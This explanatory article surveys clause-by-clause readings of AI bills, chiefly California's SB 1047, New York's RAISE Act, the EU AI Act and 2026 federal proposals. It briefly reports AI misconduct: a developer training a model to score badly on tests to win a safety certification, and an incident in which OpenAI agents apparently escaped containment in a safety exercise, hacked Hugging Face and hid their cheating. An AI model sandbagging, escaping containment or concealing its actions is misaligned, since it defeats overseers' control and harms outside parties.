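# Close reading of AI bills: clause-by-clause commentary and what it has achieved

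## What is a close reading of an AI bill, and how is one done?

A close reading of an AI bill is a clause-by-clause commentary on its wording that sets out what each clause would require and of whom. It can reveal details that a summary leaves out, as it did with SB 1047, a California bill of 2024. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, told the public that the bill set safety standards for the largest AI systems, created a public computing cluster, prevented price discrimination, made sellers of computing power identify their customers, and protected whistleblowers. In February 2024, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that list in *On the Proposed California SB 1047* and then worked through the bill section by section. He noticed two details that the list did not reveal. An AI's unsafe behavior counted as a reportable incident only if no user had asked for it, and a developer could certify a model as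 safe because it scored below another model on standard tests, which the developer could arrange by training the model to do badly on them.

SB 1047 dealt with catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models. It would have required companies training models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP) to write and follow a safety plan, test for dangerous abilities and keep the means to shut the model down. The state's Attorney General would have enforced it. The legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

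### Who reads bills this way

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls the practice RTFB, for "read the bill". Dean Ball read the same text in the same month and opposed it in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*; he and Mowshowitz disagreed about what it required. Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, was then working on state and local policy at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. He moved to the Mercatus Center at George Mason University later in 2024 and advised the White House on AI policy in 2025. He told readers that he was not a lawyer and might get legal nuances wrong. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt spent about four hours on *Thoughts on SB 1047* and warned that he might have missed things. Lawyers do this work too. After the veto, the law professors Alan Rozenshtein and Kevin Frazier discussed the bill's contents with Ball on a Lawfare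 podcast.

Committee staff, law firms and reporters also cover bills, but for other purposes. Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) wrote 38 pages on SB 1047 for a hearing on April 2. They restated existing law, paraphrased the bill in numbered points, reported the arguments of supporters and opponents, and flagged weaknesses for senators about to vote. Law firms write for clients who may have to comply. Foley & Lardner (2024) sorted the duties by stage, starting with what a developer must have in place before training, and warned that the effect on companies using models in-house was unclear. Reporters cover the dispute. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, reported Wiener's comparison of the two camps to the Jets and the Sharks. Close readers usually argue for a verdict on the bill, which committee staff seldom do openly, but they print the clauses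 at issue so that others can check their interpretations.

### The steps

The reader first has to find the current text. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists nine further versions of SB 1047 dated between March 20 and August 19, 2024. Amended bills in California show deleted words struck through beside the new ones, but the strike-through disappears when someone copies the text. In a copy of the April 16 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), one sentence therefore reads "shall may determine". The amendment had replaced "shall" with "may", turning an obligation into an option, and the copy keeps both words. Mowshowitz warned readers about this problem in *Guide to SB 1047* in August, and his post also contains one such pair, "any all".

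The next step is to read the definitions, because they determine whom a law covers. Ball starts with them, and thinks they often reveal what a bill's authors intended. Early versions of SB 1047 defined a "hazardous capability" partly by a threshold of $500 million in damage, and some critics treated that threshold as the only condition. Mowshowitz, in *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047*, pointed out that the damage had to come from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from an AI acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. The definition also included a vaguer category of other threats "of comparable severity".

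Readers of a later bill had trouble with both of these steps. In June 2025, Mowshowitz's *RTFB* went through New York's RAISE Act, a transparency bill that both houses had just passed and that has since become law. The bill defined a "frontier model" as either a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a computing cost above $100 million, or a model distilled from one. Distillation means training a second, usually cheaper model to imitate the first until it has similar abilities. Mowshowitz quoted a condition that the distillation had to cost more than $5 million.

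On LessWrong, where the post also appeared, a commenter told Mowshowitz that the text on the New York Senate's website had no such condition. The commenter thought the omission serious and gave the example of a hedge fund that has spent $100 million on its own specialized models, including one that cost $5 million. Without the condition, the fund might fall under the law if an intern then spent a couple of hundred dollars distilling one of Meta's largest models. Another reader traced the mismatch to the site's download link, which led to version A6453A even though A6453B had replaced it. A commenter on the newsletter dated the two versions to June 3 and June 9 and added that the second had dropped the whistleblower protections entirely.

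The hedge fund was probably never in danger. The bill's main duties fell on a "large developer", a definition that another commenter quoted, apparently from the older version. To qualify, a developer needed at least one frontier model with a computing cost above $5 million and more than $100 million in total spending on training frontier models. The intern's cheap copy would be the fund's only frontier model, so the fund would meet neither test. The older text also contained the $5 million condition, but in a different definition. Another comment in the thread made a valid criticism of the first kind of frontier model, which had to pass both a compute test and a cost test. A model that used more than 10^26 FLOP but cost $99 million would escape, and falling hardware prices would make it easier to stay below the cost threshold.

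Once the terms are settled, the reader traces who owes which duty. Mowshowitz did this for SB 1047 with a flow chart in his May 2024 Q&A. A developer whose model was not a covered model had no duties. Neither did someone who modified another company's model, because the duties stayed with the original developer (the drafts at that time set no limit on this). A developer training a new covered model could claim a "limited duty exemption" by certifying that the model was no more capable than one already considered safe. Otherwise it had to secure the model, build a shutdown capability, follow official guidance and write a safety protocol. The reader also checks the verb in each clause. By August the wording was that a developer "shall consider" outside guidance, which obliges it to weigh the guidance but not necessarily to follow it.

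Exceptions can reverse the apparent meaning of a rule. Some critics mistook the limited duty exemption for a license that anyone would need before training a model, but it was optional and applied only to covered models. The August text also had an easily missed exception, under which harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

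Penalty and enforcement clauses show how much force a bill's duties have. In the bill as introduced, the Attorney General could seek a fine of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, without showing that anyone had been harmed. Injunctions, which are court orders to stop or correct something, required harm or an imminent risk of it. In the August text quoted by Mowshowitz, fines required harm or an imminent risk and the clause on injunctions no longer mentioned either, a change that a reader comparing only the percentages would have missed.

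The next step is to test the wording against hypothetical cases. Quintin Pope, a critic of SB 1047, noted that cybercriminals cause about $12.5 billion in damage a year by the FBI's count. If 5 percent of them used whichever open model was best at the time, that model would be involved in some $625 million of damage, above the bill's damage threshold, even if it made none of the crimes worse. Mowshowitz answered that ordinary email fraud was neither an attack on critical infrastructure nor the act of an autonomous AI. The bill also required that the harm be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. Mowshowitz still thought the worry reasonable, because "comparable severity" could be given a hostile interpretation.

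So he took the last step and proposed replacement wording. One addition would have limited the vague item to acute, concentrated harm. Another would have changed the bill's test, which considered how hard a harm would be to cause without any covered model at all. Under that test, a developer might be held responsible because a criminal had used its model for payroll, so he suggested inserting "other than access to other covered models that are known to be safe". Proposing wording makes the critic identify a specific fault and gives the bill's drafters a fix they can accept or reject.

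### A worked example: "full shutdown"

Before training a covered model, a developer under SB 1047 had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The phrase alarmed people who work with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the model's numerical parameters) for anyone to download and run. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune (2024) that this "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community, because programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone might delete. Other critics said open-weight developers could not comply. They were right if a full shutdown meant stopping every copy, since developers cannot stop copies on other people's computers.

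The answer is in the definition of "full shutdown", which much of the early commentary left out. Benesch's *California Senator Scott Wiener Introduced New Bill* (2024), a law-firm alert, used the phrase "kill switch" in its headline. The Senate Judiciary Committee staff used the same phrase and omitted "full shutdown" from their list of defined terms. Ball quoted the duty without the definition.

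As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on machines "within custody, control, or possession of a person". Mowshowitz took this to mean the developer's own machines, which is the natural reading because the duty falls on the developer. But the drafting was loose enough that a literal reader could apply the clause to a stranger's laptop, since the bill defined "person" as any individual, firm or other private group. The critics' case had some basis in this version, and the April 16 text kept the phrase.

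Later amendments, some of which Mowshowitz listed as "clarifications" in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, narrowed the definition of a full shutdown. By June, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), it covered the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". That limit was attached only to derivatives, but the bill's definition of "derivative" included an unmodified copy. A downloaded copy was therefore a derivative outside the developer's control, and the committee told the open-source community that it could "rest easy". The August text attached "controlled by a developer" to the model as well. It also changed "any of the following" to "all", which explains the stray "any all" in Mowshowitz's post. Under the June wording, a developer could have halted training, left the model running and still claimed a full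 shutdown.

The objection that open-weight developers could not comply fails under the August wording. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio (2024), who supported the bill, described the limit as a deliberate exception for open-source developers. Other complaints about open models did not depend on this clause. For example, Tech Policy Press' *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* also criticized the duty to trace an AI system's actions back to the underlying model, which open developers have no obvious way to fulfill.

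The limit made it possible for open-weight developers to meet the shutdown duty, but it also made the duty nearly useless against their models. Mowshowitz, a supporter of the bill, had pointed out in February that the definition would fail when a full shutdown was really needed, because the purpose of a shutdown is that it happens everywhere. The developer of a dangerous open-weight model could switch off its own servers and comply fully while thousands of copies kept running elsewhere.

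### Other forms

A close reading can also take the form of an annotated bill. The website SB53.info printed the full text of SB 53, the narrower transparency bill that California enacted in 2025, with notes on its political and scientific background. Its creator supported the bill but kept the site neutral, for readers new to the subject. Printing the full text lets readers see provisions that the annotator overlooks. When the creator published a separate summary, a reader pointed out that it left out section 22757.12(d), on risks from models that companies use internally.

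*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) applies the method to a blueprint rather than a bill. OpenAI published the blueprint, a proposal for a federal AI law, on June 2, 2026. Sixteen days later Khan, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, reprinted the text with analysis between the passages, asking what each provision would need to work. The provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability depend on the term "severe risk", which the blueprint never defines. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would have to evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block one, and a developer could go ahead with a release if the evaluation missed its deadline.

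Khan also looked at the order in which the provisions could take effect, which a reader can easily overlook when going clause by clause. Congress could preempt state laws, displacing them with a federal one, well before anyone had worked out how to measure the risks the federal system was meant to control. The state laws would then be gone before their replacement worked. A missing definition matters less in a company's blueprint than in a bill, because Congress would have to write the statute anyway. But the evaluator's lack of power to block a release is a design choice, and legislators who copied the blueprint would copy that too.

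## Why did two careful readers of SB 1047 disagree about what it said?

In February 2024, Ball and Mowshowitz both read SB 1047 as Senator Wiener introduced it on February 7 and came to opposite conclusions. Ball wrote that it would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". Mowshowitz replied that it would do almost nothing to anyone except a handful of companies. He added that "at least one of myself and Dean Ball is extremely mistaken" about its contents, and both of them were, on different points.

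Much of the dispute concerned the "positive safety determination", which later became the limited duty exemption. A developer could make one if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. Otherwise, it had to fulfil the bill's main duties before training the model.

### Which models counted

The bill covered a model if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 FLOP "in 2024", or if one could reasonably expect it to perform similarly to such a model on the benchmarks commonly used to test models' abilities. A model that fell short on one benchmark but had "otherwise similar general capability" also counted.

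Ball noticed that the performance test set no minimum for computing power. He wrote that almost every week a new open-source model matched GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in 2022, at a small fraction of its size. He therefore expected the bill to cover startups as well as large corporations. Mowshowitz answered that at most three existing models would qualify: GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and perhaps Claude. He said that no open-weight model came close, and that Mistral and Meta might have to worry later.

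Mowshowitz was right about existing models, and he may even have counted too many as covered. *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape* (Rinehart, 2024) gives estimates of about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Gemini Ultra. Both are below the threshold, so the definition could cover these models only if they performed as well as a model above it. By May, Mowshowitz thought the definition probably covered no available model.

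But a law applies for years, and over that time Ball had the better argument. Mowshowitz paraphrased the test as whether a model was as good as current state-of-the-art models, a bar that would rise as the field advanced. In the bill, the comparison is with a model trained on 10^26 FLOP in 2024, and "state-of-the-art" only describes the models that the benchmarks usually measure. A commenter on Mowshowitz's May post pointed out that 2024's best performance would get easier to match. Wiener had told the public that the standards would not apply to startups, but the bill had no exemption based on company size.

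Mowshowitz also wrote, in answer to concerns about small developers, that any model behind the frontier could automatically get a positive safety determination. The bill did allow one for a model that scored lower on every relevant benchmark than another model, but that other model had to either have a positive safety determination itself or be a non-covered model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. If OpenAI and Google released stronger models under safeguards without certifying them as safe, a startup could not qualify by scoring below them.

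### Permission to train

Ball objected that the bill applied the precautionary principle before training, requiring a developer to rule out dangers in a model that did not yet exist. Mowshowitz read the bill as allowing a developer that could not certify its model beforehand to train it, test it and certify it afterwards. "But no one is saying you cannot train, unless I am missing something?" he wrote.

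Mowshowitz had listed the main duties in subsection 22603(b) but left out clause (9), which Ball had quoted. It required a developer to "refrain from initiating training" if there remained an "unreasonable risk" that a person, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

The clause was narrow, applying only to new, non-derivative covered models that had no positive safety determination. The word "remains" implies that the developer judges the risk after putting its safeguards in place, and only an unreasonable risk would stop the training. No official had to approve the run in advance, although the Attorney General could sue later. Ball himself wrote that developers who completed the required steps could proceed.

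Still, developers would have had to judge how dangerous an unbuilt model might be. Ball doubted that anyone could, because models often acquire unexpected abilities during training. Mowshowitz agreed, writing that if a model is worth training, its developer probably cannot know in advance that it is safe.

A matching clause, 22603(d)(3), barred release while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Mowshowitz overlooked it. He was surprised that a developer could deploy a model it had failed to certify, and he worried that the section did not take the danger seriously. The clause matters most for open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), a committed person could remove the safeguards from the leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

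Ball's claim about open source is therefore true of dangerous frontier models but not of "all new" models. In May, he conceded in Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047* that the bill would not outlaw any current model, and he limited his claim to future models at or near the frontier.

### Perjury

A developer that made a positive safety determination before training had to certify the basis for that determination "under penalty of perjury" to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. Ball wrote that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety "would be guilty of a felony", even if the developer had no part in the harmful incident. Y Combinator, a startup accelerator, later promoted the similar idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse.

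Both were wrong about perjury. As Brookings explained, a person commits perjury in California only by willfully stating that something is true while knowing that it is false, so an honest mistake does not qualify. The bill dealt with mistakes separately. Under 22603(h), a developer could not rely on an unreasonable determination, such as one that ignored a risk another company had already identified. A developer who made one still owed all the ordinary duties and could face civil fines for neglecting them.

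Ball returned to the subject in May. Wiener had said the charge was for lying to the government, and Ball asked what lying would mean when a developer certifies that no one can misuse its model. He thought a provision on jury instructions answered this, because it listed factors such as the "rigor and detail" of a developer's safety protocol. He quoted the factors but not the subparagraph before them, which in the February bill limits the instructions to "actions brought by individuals injured by a hazardous capability", meaning civil suits, not perjury trials.

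His other evidence was better. The Senate Appropriations Committee had listed "increased incarceration costs" among the bill's expenses, and the bill did extend the crime of perjury to a new kind of document.

Mowshowitz argued in May that the risk of prosecution was negligible. He cited 300 to 400 federal perjury prosecutions a year, out of more than 80,000 criminal cases, and nine convictions in California in 2022 for perjury, contempt and intimidation combined, none of them in the Northern District. The California figure appears to be federal too, because the Northern District is a federal court district. A false certification to a California agency would be a state crime, so these numbers are weak evidence of how often prosecutors would bring such a case. Brookings also described perjury charges as rare, because intent is hard to prove, but acknowledged a warning that an ambitious prosecutor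 could abuse the provision. The legislature removed the perjury provision in August.

### Harms "of comparable severity"

The bill attached its $500 million threshold to two specific harms, but critics feared that under the vaguer category of threats "of comparable severity", $500 million in damage of any kind would be enough. Mowshowitz replied that this reading would make the other conditions pointless. If losses from ordinary phishing counted, the drafters could have written one line about $500 million instead of specifying critical infrastructure or autonomous conduct. Lawyers call this principle the canon against surplusage, under which courts prefer an interpretation that gives every part of a statute some effect.

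One commenter found the argument fairly persuasive but wanted to hear from a lawyer. Another thought that a court could respect the canon and still read the category broadly. The court could hold that the two named harms needed $500 million in damage, while other harms qualified if they were worse in kind but less costly, or milder but more costly. Each item in the list would still have a function, but the last would have almost no practical limit. Mowshowitz's own reading was partly in line with this, since he thought that many small incidents, such as medical errors, could count if the total damage ran to billions of dollars.

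The bill did not define "severity", and Section 7 required courts to interpret the whole act "liberally" to achieve its purposes. Mowshowitz had passed over Sections 6 to 9 as boilerplate. A court might do the same, but a judge who took Section 7 seriously would resolve doubts in favor of public safety and so adopt the broader reading. The surplusage argument makes Mowshowitz's interpretation more natural, but a developer's lawyer could not have promised that a court would accept it.

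### How much to trust the enforcers

Even where the bill's words were plain, Ball and Mowshowitz expected officials to apply them differently. The bill required developers without a positive safety determination to implement "all covered guidance", which included official guidance, industry best practices, standards from standard-setting bodies, and practices "commonly or generally recognized by relevant experts in academia or the nonprofit sector". Ball took "all" literally and asked what would happen when these sources contradicted one another. Mowshowitz replied that the law does not work that way and that California would decide which standards applied. The bill did not expressly assign that decision to anyone, though a court would have had to make it in any lawsuit.

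Mowshowitz complained that critics assume officials enforce every law exactly as written. If they did, he wrote, everyone would be in jail within the week. But the bill gave officials less freedom than he supposed. Under 22606(a), the Attorney General "shall commence a civil action" on reasonable cause to believe that someone is violating the law, and a drafter who wanted to leave the choice open would have written "may". Expecting lenient enforcement is also awkward for a supporter like Mowshowitz, who worried that the penalties were too weak and that anyone who wanted to ignore the law probably could.

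Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that a reader should take the positions of an overly cautious company lawyer, a judge ruling on the law's validity, and an administrator who wants to push its limits. The lawyer matters even if the state never sues, because a company may drop a project on legal advice alone. On administrators, Rinehart noted that the Federal Communications Commission has been in and out of court for two decades over how it interprets its authority, and that the Food and Drug Administration was challenged for regulating tobacco under its powers over drugs and devices.

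Ball made a similar argument about SB 1047's own regulator, the Frontier Model Division. By May the bill had the Division issue guidance on the thresholds for covered models, and Ball pointed out in Hyperdimensional that developers' fees and fines would fund it. An agency that helps define whom it regulates and is funded by them has a reason to widen its reach. The February text weakened that incentive by capping the fees at the Division's reasonable costs and leaving the spending to the legislature, but more covered models would still have meant a larger office.

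Rinehart also accused Mowshowitz of naivety about legal processes, citing section 22605, which required sellers of computing power to publish uniform prices and avoid "unlawful discrimination". Mowshowitz had wondered why a law would forbid what was already illegal, and Rinehart replied that the purpose was to regulate rates, as governments have done in telecommunications. The criticism is only partly fair, because in his next paragraph Mowshowitz had raised much the same concern, asking whether sellers would become "a kind of common carrier", unable to make individual deals.

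Reading for the worst case can also produce mistakes. To show where a duty of "reasonable" care might lead, Rinehart quoted a blog commenter who applied the Learned Hand formula from negligence law. The formula requires a company to take any precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would avert (the chance of an accident times the damage it would do). The commenter assumed a 10 percent chance of $100 trillion in damage, roughly the value of the world economy, and concluded that any precaution costing up to $10 trillion was justified. Rinehart called the result absurd and blamed the attempt to write such ideas into law, but the mistake is in the calculation, which assumes that a single precaution removes the entire risk. A precaution that only lowered the risk from 10 percent to 9.999 percent would justify spending up to $1 billion.

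In May, Mowshowitz accepted that imagining a hostile government is a good way to find powers that officials could abuse, but he objected to treating the exercise as a forecast. Whether it is a good forecast depends on how often agencies stretch vague powers. Rinehart gave two federal examples and Mowshowitz gave a thought experiment, but none of the three men offered data on how often this happens.

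### The Brookings list of misrepresentations

On September 27, 2024, two days before the veto, the Brookings Institution published an article accusing the bill's opponents of misrepresenting it in four ways. Brookings attributes such articles to their authors alone. The authors urged Governor Newsom to base his decision on the bill's text, and they listed no errors by supporters.

They were right about perjury, and right that opponents exaggerated in saying developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" a model's safety. By then the bill required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full or practical certainty. But Ball had been criticizing the February text, which had no such definition and set a stricter standard. To make a positive safety determination under that text, a developer had to rule out even the possibility that a model might come close to a hazardous capability,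 with a margin for safety.

The article also made errors on the other two points. It described earlier versions of the "full shutdown" clause as unambiguously limited to models under the developer's control, although the wording was "of a person". It also argued that the bill had never threatened startups because the original definition of a covered model depended only on computing power. But the February definition included the performance test on which Ball had based his whole argument about startups. Perhaps the authors were working from later drafts.

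### Does the Sanders–Casar ban cover today's models?

Readers had a similar dispute in 2026 over a federal bill to ban superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on September 3 in a press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which called it "forthcoming legislation". Axios noted in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that they had not yet released the full text.

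Critics had a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covered AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. "Match" is a lower bar than "surpass", the word Sanders's office used the same day in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*.

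The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus opposed the proposal within hours. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he reproduced a post with the "match or exceed" wording. He objected that a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI was too broad, and that the sponsors were naive about how hard it is to measure AI against people.

The sponsors unveiled the bill itself on September 23. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported for the Associated Press that the bill defined superintelligence as a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability or could plan and execute humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Going by that report, the definition no longer included the word "match", which had provided the easiest argument that the ban covered existing models.

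But the bill also banned any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". It defined this as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and listed six, as quoted in the libertarian magazine Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). No one could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first was "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported others, including the capacity to deceive humans and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

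Reason then compared the list with the sponsors' press release, which said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, both listed traits. If the sponsors' description is accurate, their bill would outlaw the leading models now in use. Greatly accelerating research is enough to qualify, so it would not help a defender much to argue that "automate" means running the whole process without people. Reason also cited an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI used in research.

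Deception is also hard to exclude. Sanders's announcement referred to an incident in which, according to Axios, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide their cheating.

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call. That may be true, but the bill bans precursor traits separately from its pause on advanced development, so a system with a listed trait would be illegal whether or not the pause applied to it. Trusting prosecutors to be sensible is also riskier with this bill than it was with SB 1047's perjury clause, since penalties run to 20 years in prison and, according to Reason, a reckless violation is enough. Marcus could not have raised any of this on September 3, because the summary had no list of precursor traits.

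## Which drafting errors have close readings caught?

### Derivative models in SB 1047

In the spring of 2024, critics of SB 1047 found a gap in its rules for modified models. The bill exempted anyone who modified another company's model from its main duties, and it counted the result as a derivative unless it was "entirely independently trained". A company could therefore start from another developer's model, do nearly all the work of building a new one, and still avoid those duties.

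Quintin Pope and Jon Askonas pointed out that someone could do this with any open model, even a harmless one, and leave its original developer responsible for the result. The pseudonymous commentator xlr8harder argued that a developer might not even be able to release untrained weights, since any model a stranger later trained from them would count as a derivative. Charles Foster added that someone might combine a safe model with another company's dangerous one. Mowshowitz, who collected these objections in his May Q&A, expected courts to reject such absurd results but saw no reason to risk it.

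His own example was a fictional company, Acme, that starts with Meta's Llama-3 400B and trains it with a further 10^27 FLOP to create Acme-5, a model at the level of GPT-5. Meta later reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train the Llama model. Acme would have done 26 times as much training as Meta, or 96 percent of the total. Successive texts would have treated Acme-5 as follows:

| Text | When a modified model became a new one | Acme-5 |
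|---|---|---|
| Bill, February to April 2024 | Never | Derivative |
| Mowshowitz's proposal, May | Further training above a set share of the original compute (10, 25 or 50 percent), or above 10^26 FLOP | New on both tests |
| Bill as amended in May | Fine-tuning above 25 percent of the original compute | New |
| Bill in June | Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP | New, but under a different rule |
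| Bill in August | The same, if the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million | New, but under a different rule |

Under the earliest text, Meta would have been responsible for Acme-5 if Llama-3 400B counted as a covered model. If Llama-3 400B did not count, nobody would have owed the main duties for Acme-5, a model far above the bill's threshold.

The June and August versions are less straightforward than they look. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on June 18, listed two ways for a model to be covered. A developer could train it with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million, or could make it by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Acme used 33 times the fine-tuning threshold. But the fine-tuning rule applied only to someone who started with a covered model, and Llama-3 400B fell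 short of 10^26 FLOP. (The test based on performance had gone by then.)

Acme-5 would therefore have had to qualify under the general rule, as a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It would have qualified if "trained" includes further training, which is the natural reading. Acme's lawyers could have objected that the bill had a separate rule for fine-tuning, which it defined as adjusting a trained model's weights by exposing it to more data, and that Acme had done exactly this. The definition of "developer" weakens their argument, because it included anyone who fine-tuned "an existing model" with enough computing power, whether or not that model was covered.

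The $10 million floor protected small companies and researchers who modify large models, but it left the original developers responsible for every modification that cost less. Mowshowitz expected 3 × 10^25 FLOP to cost less than $10 million by January 2027. From then on, the dollar figure would determine who was responsible, and as prices fell, others could do more training while the original developer remained responsible for the result.

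Nick Moran, another critic, thought it unfair to hold the original developer responsible at all. He compared it to banning the sale of blank books because a buyer might write something dangerous in them. His example was a model that had learned no chemistry until someone fine-tuned it on manuals for chemical weapons. Mowshowitz replied that most of the cost of a dangerous book is in writing it, whereas here the model was expensive and fine-tuning it was cheap. He accepted the comparison when the fine-tuning cost about as much as the original training.

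A commenter on LessWrong, apparently Foster, welcomed the fixes but expected more gaps like them. He suggested a general duty instead, under which a developer should ensure that releasing its model would not make dangerous capabilities significantly easier to acquire. This rule would need no list of special cases, but a company would have no number to check before starting work. The August text partly combined the two approaches by keeping the numerical thresholds and excluding harms that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled.

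### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union also had to decide when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it, and it left the answer out of its AI Act, which it adopted in 2024. The Act's duties are in its binding text, which consists of 113 articles and the annexes. Its 180 recitals explain the law's purposes, and courts use them to interpret unclear articles, but a recital cannot create a duty that the articles lack. The European Commission also publishes guidelines on how it understands the Act. Companies tend to follow these, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

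Academic lawyers, rather than newsletter writers such as Mowshowitz and Ball, have done the best-known close readings of the EU AI Act. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius analyzed the Commission's April 2021 proposal. They found that some provisions would achieve little and others had legal effects few people would expect.

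The draft ban on manipulative AI was one of the weak provisions. It applied to subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort a person's behavior in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that harm often builds up gradually, without any single event serious enough to prove. Article 5 of the final Act also bans deceptive techniques, applies even if distortion is a system's effect but not its aim, and covers "significant harm" to groups as well as individuals. Harm that accumulates over time appears only in recital 29, in a passage about exploiting vulnerable people, so a victim could cite it to support an interpretation of Article 5 but could not rely on it alone.

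Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned of a more surprising problem, which was that the draft might override national laws on software for which it set no requirements. An EU law that fully harmonizes a subject prevents member states from adding their own rules on it. The draft defined AI broadly enough to include ordinary statistical methods, but it placed most of its duties on a small group of high-risk systems. The final text reduces the risk to national laws by defining AI more narrowly, and Article 2(11) lets countries keep or adopt rules that protect workers better. Some risk remains because recital 1 still describes the Act as preventing national restrictions on AI unless the Act explicitly authorizes them.

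They also noticed that the draft gave people affected by AI systems no way to complain to a regulator. Article 85 of the final Act added one. Many other critics had asked for changes like these, so we can tell from the final wording that the errors were real, but not whose reading led to the changes.

None of the final articles states how much someone must change a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, to become its "provider" and take on a provider's duties. Recital 109 says only that the duties of someone who fine-tunes a model should be limited to the modification. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP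 for an original powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other.

A third of Llama-3 400B's compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Acme used nearly 80 times that, so it would clearly be a provider, whether or not the original model had passed some threshold of its own.

For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the smallest that SB 1047 covered, the European and Californian limits are almost the same, at 3.3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. They diverge for larger models: if the original took 10^27 FLOP, a company in Europe could add 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP of its own training before it became a provider, 11 times California's limit. Neither rule deals well with a series of companies that each make a modest change, because SB 1047's August amendments counted only fine-tuning by the same developer, and the Commission's test also applies to one modifier at a time.

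### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. For three years, it would bar states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In exchange, federal law would require frontier developers to publish information and report incidents, and large ones to undergo audits by licensed organizations.

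In July an author at the Canary Institute, which was preparing comments for the sponsors, spent about a week going through the draft section by section with Claude Fable, an AI model made by Anthropic. The author thought the draft was the best-drafted federal AI bill so far and published a list of its faults. Three of them can be checked against the bill's text.

The author's most striking claim, that the draft lowered the maximum fine for fraud committed with AI, is mostly wrong. Section 131 does replace "$1,000,000" with "$2,000,000" in the laws on mail and wire fraud, then add a maximum fine of $1 million for fraud committed with the help of AI. But in the existing laws, the $1 million maximum applies only to fraud that affects a financial institution or exploits a declared disaster or emergency. For other fraud, the general limit for an individual is $250,000, or twice the gain or loss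 if that is more, so the new clause would usually raise the maximum fine for using AI.

The draft does contain a narrower error. If a criminal used AI in a wire fraud affecting a bank, the AI clause would provide for a maximum of a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison, while the same crime without AI would carry a maximum of a $2 million fine and 30 years. Readers could not find this error from the draft alone, because it prints only the words to be replaced, not the sentence around them.

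The missing inseverability clause is a more serious fault. When a court strikes down part of a law, it normally presumes that the legislature would want the rest to survive. A severability clause confirms this presumption, while an inseverability clause overrides it for named provisions, so that if one is struck down, the others become void too. The author found neither clause in the draft, and the draft's table of contents lists no section for either.

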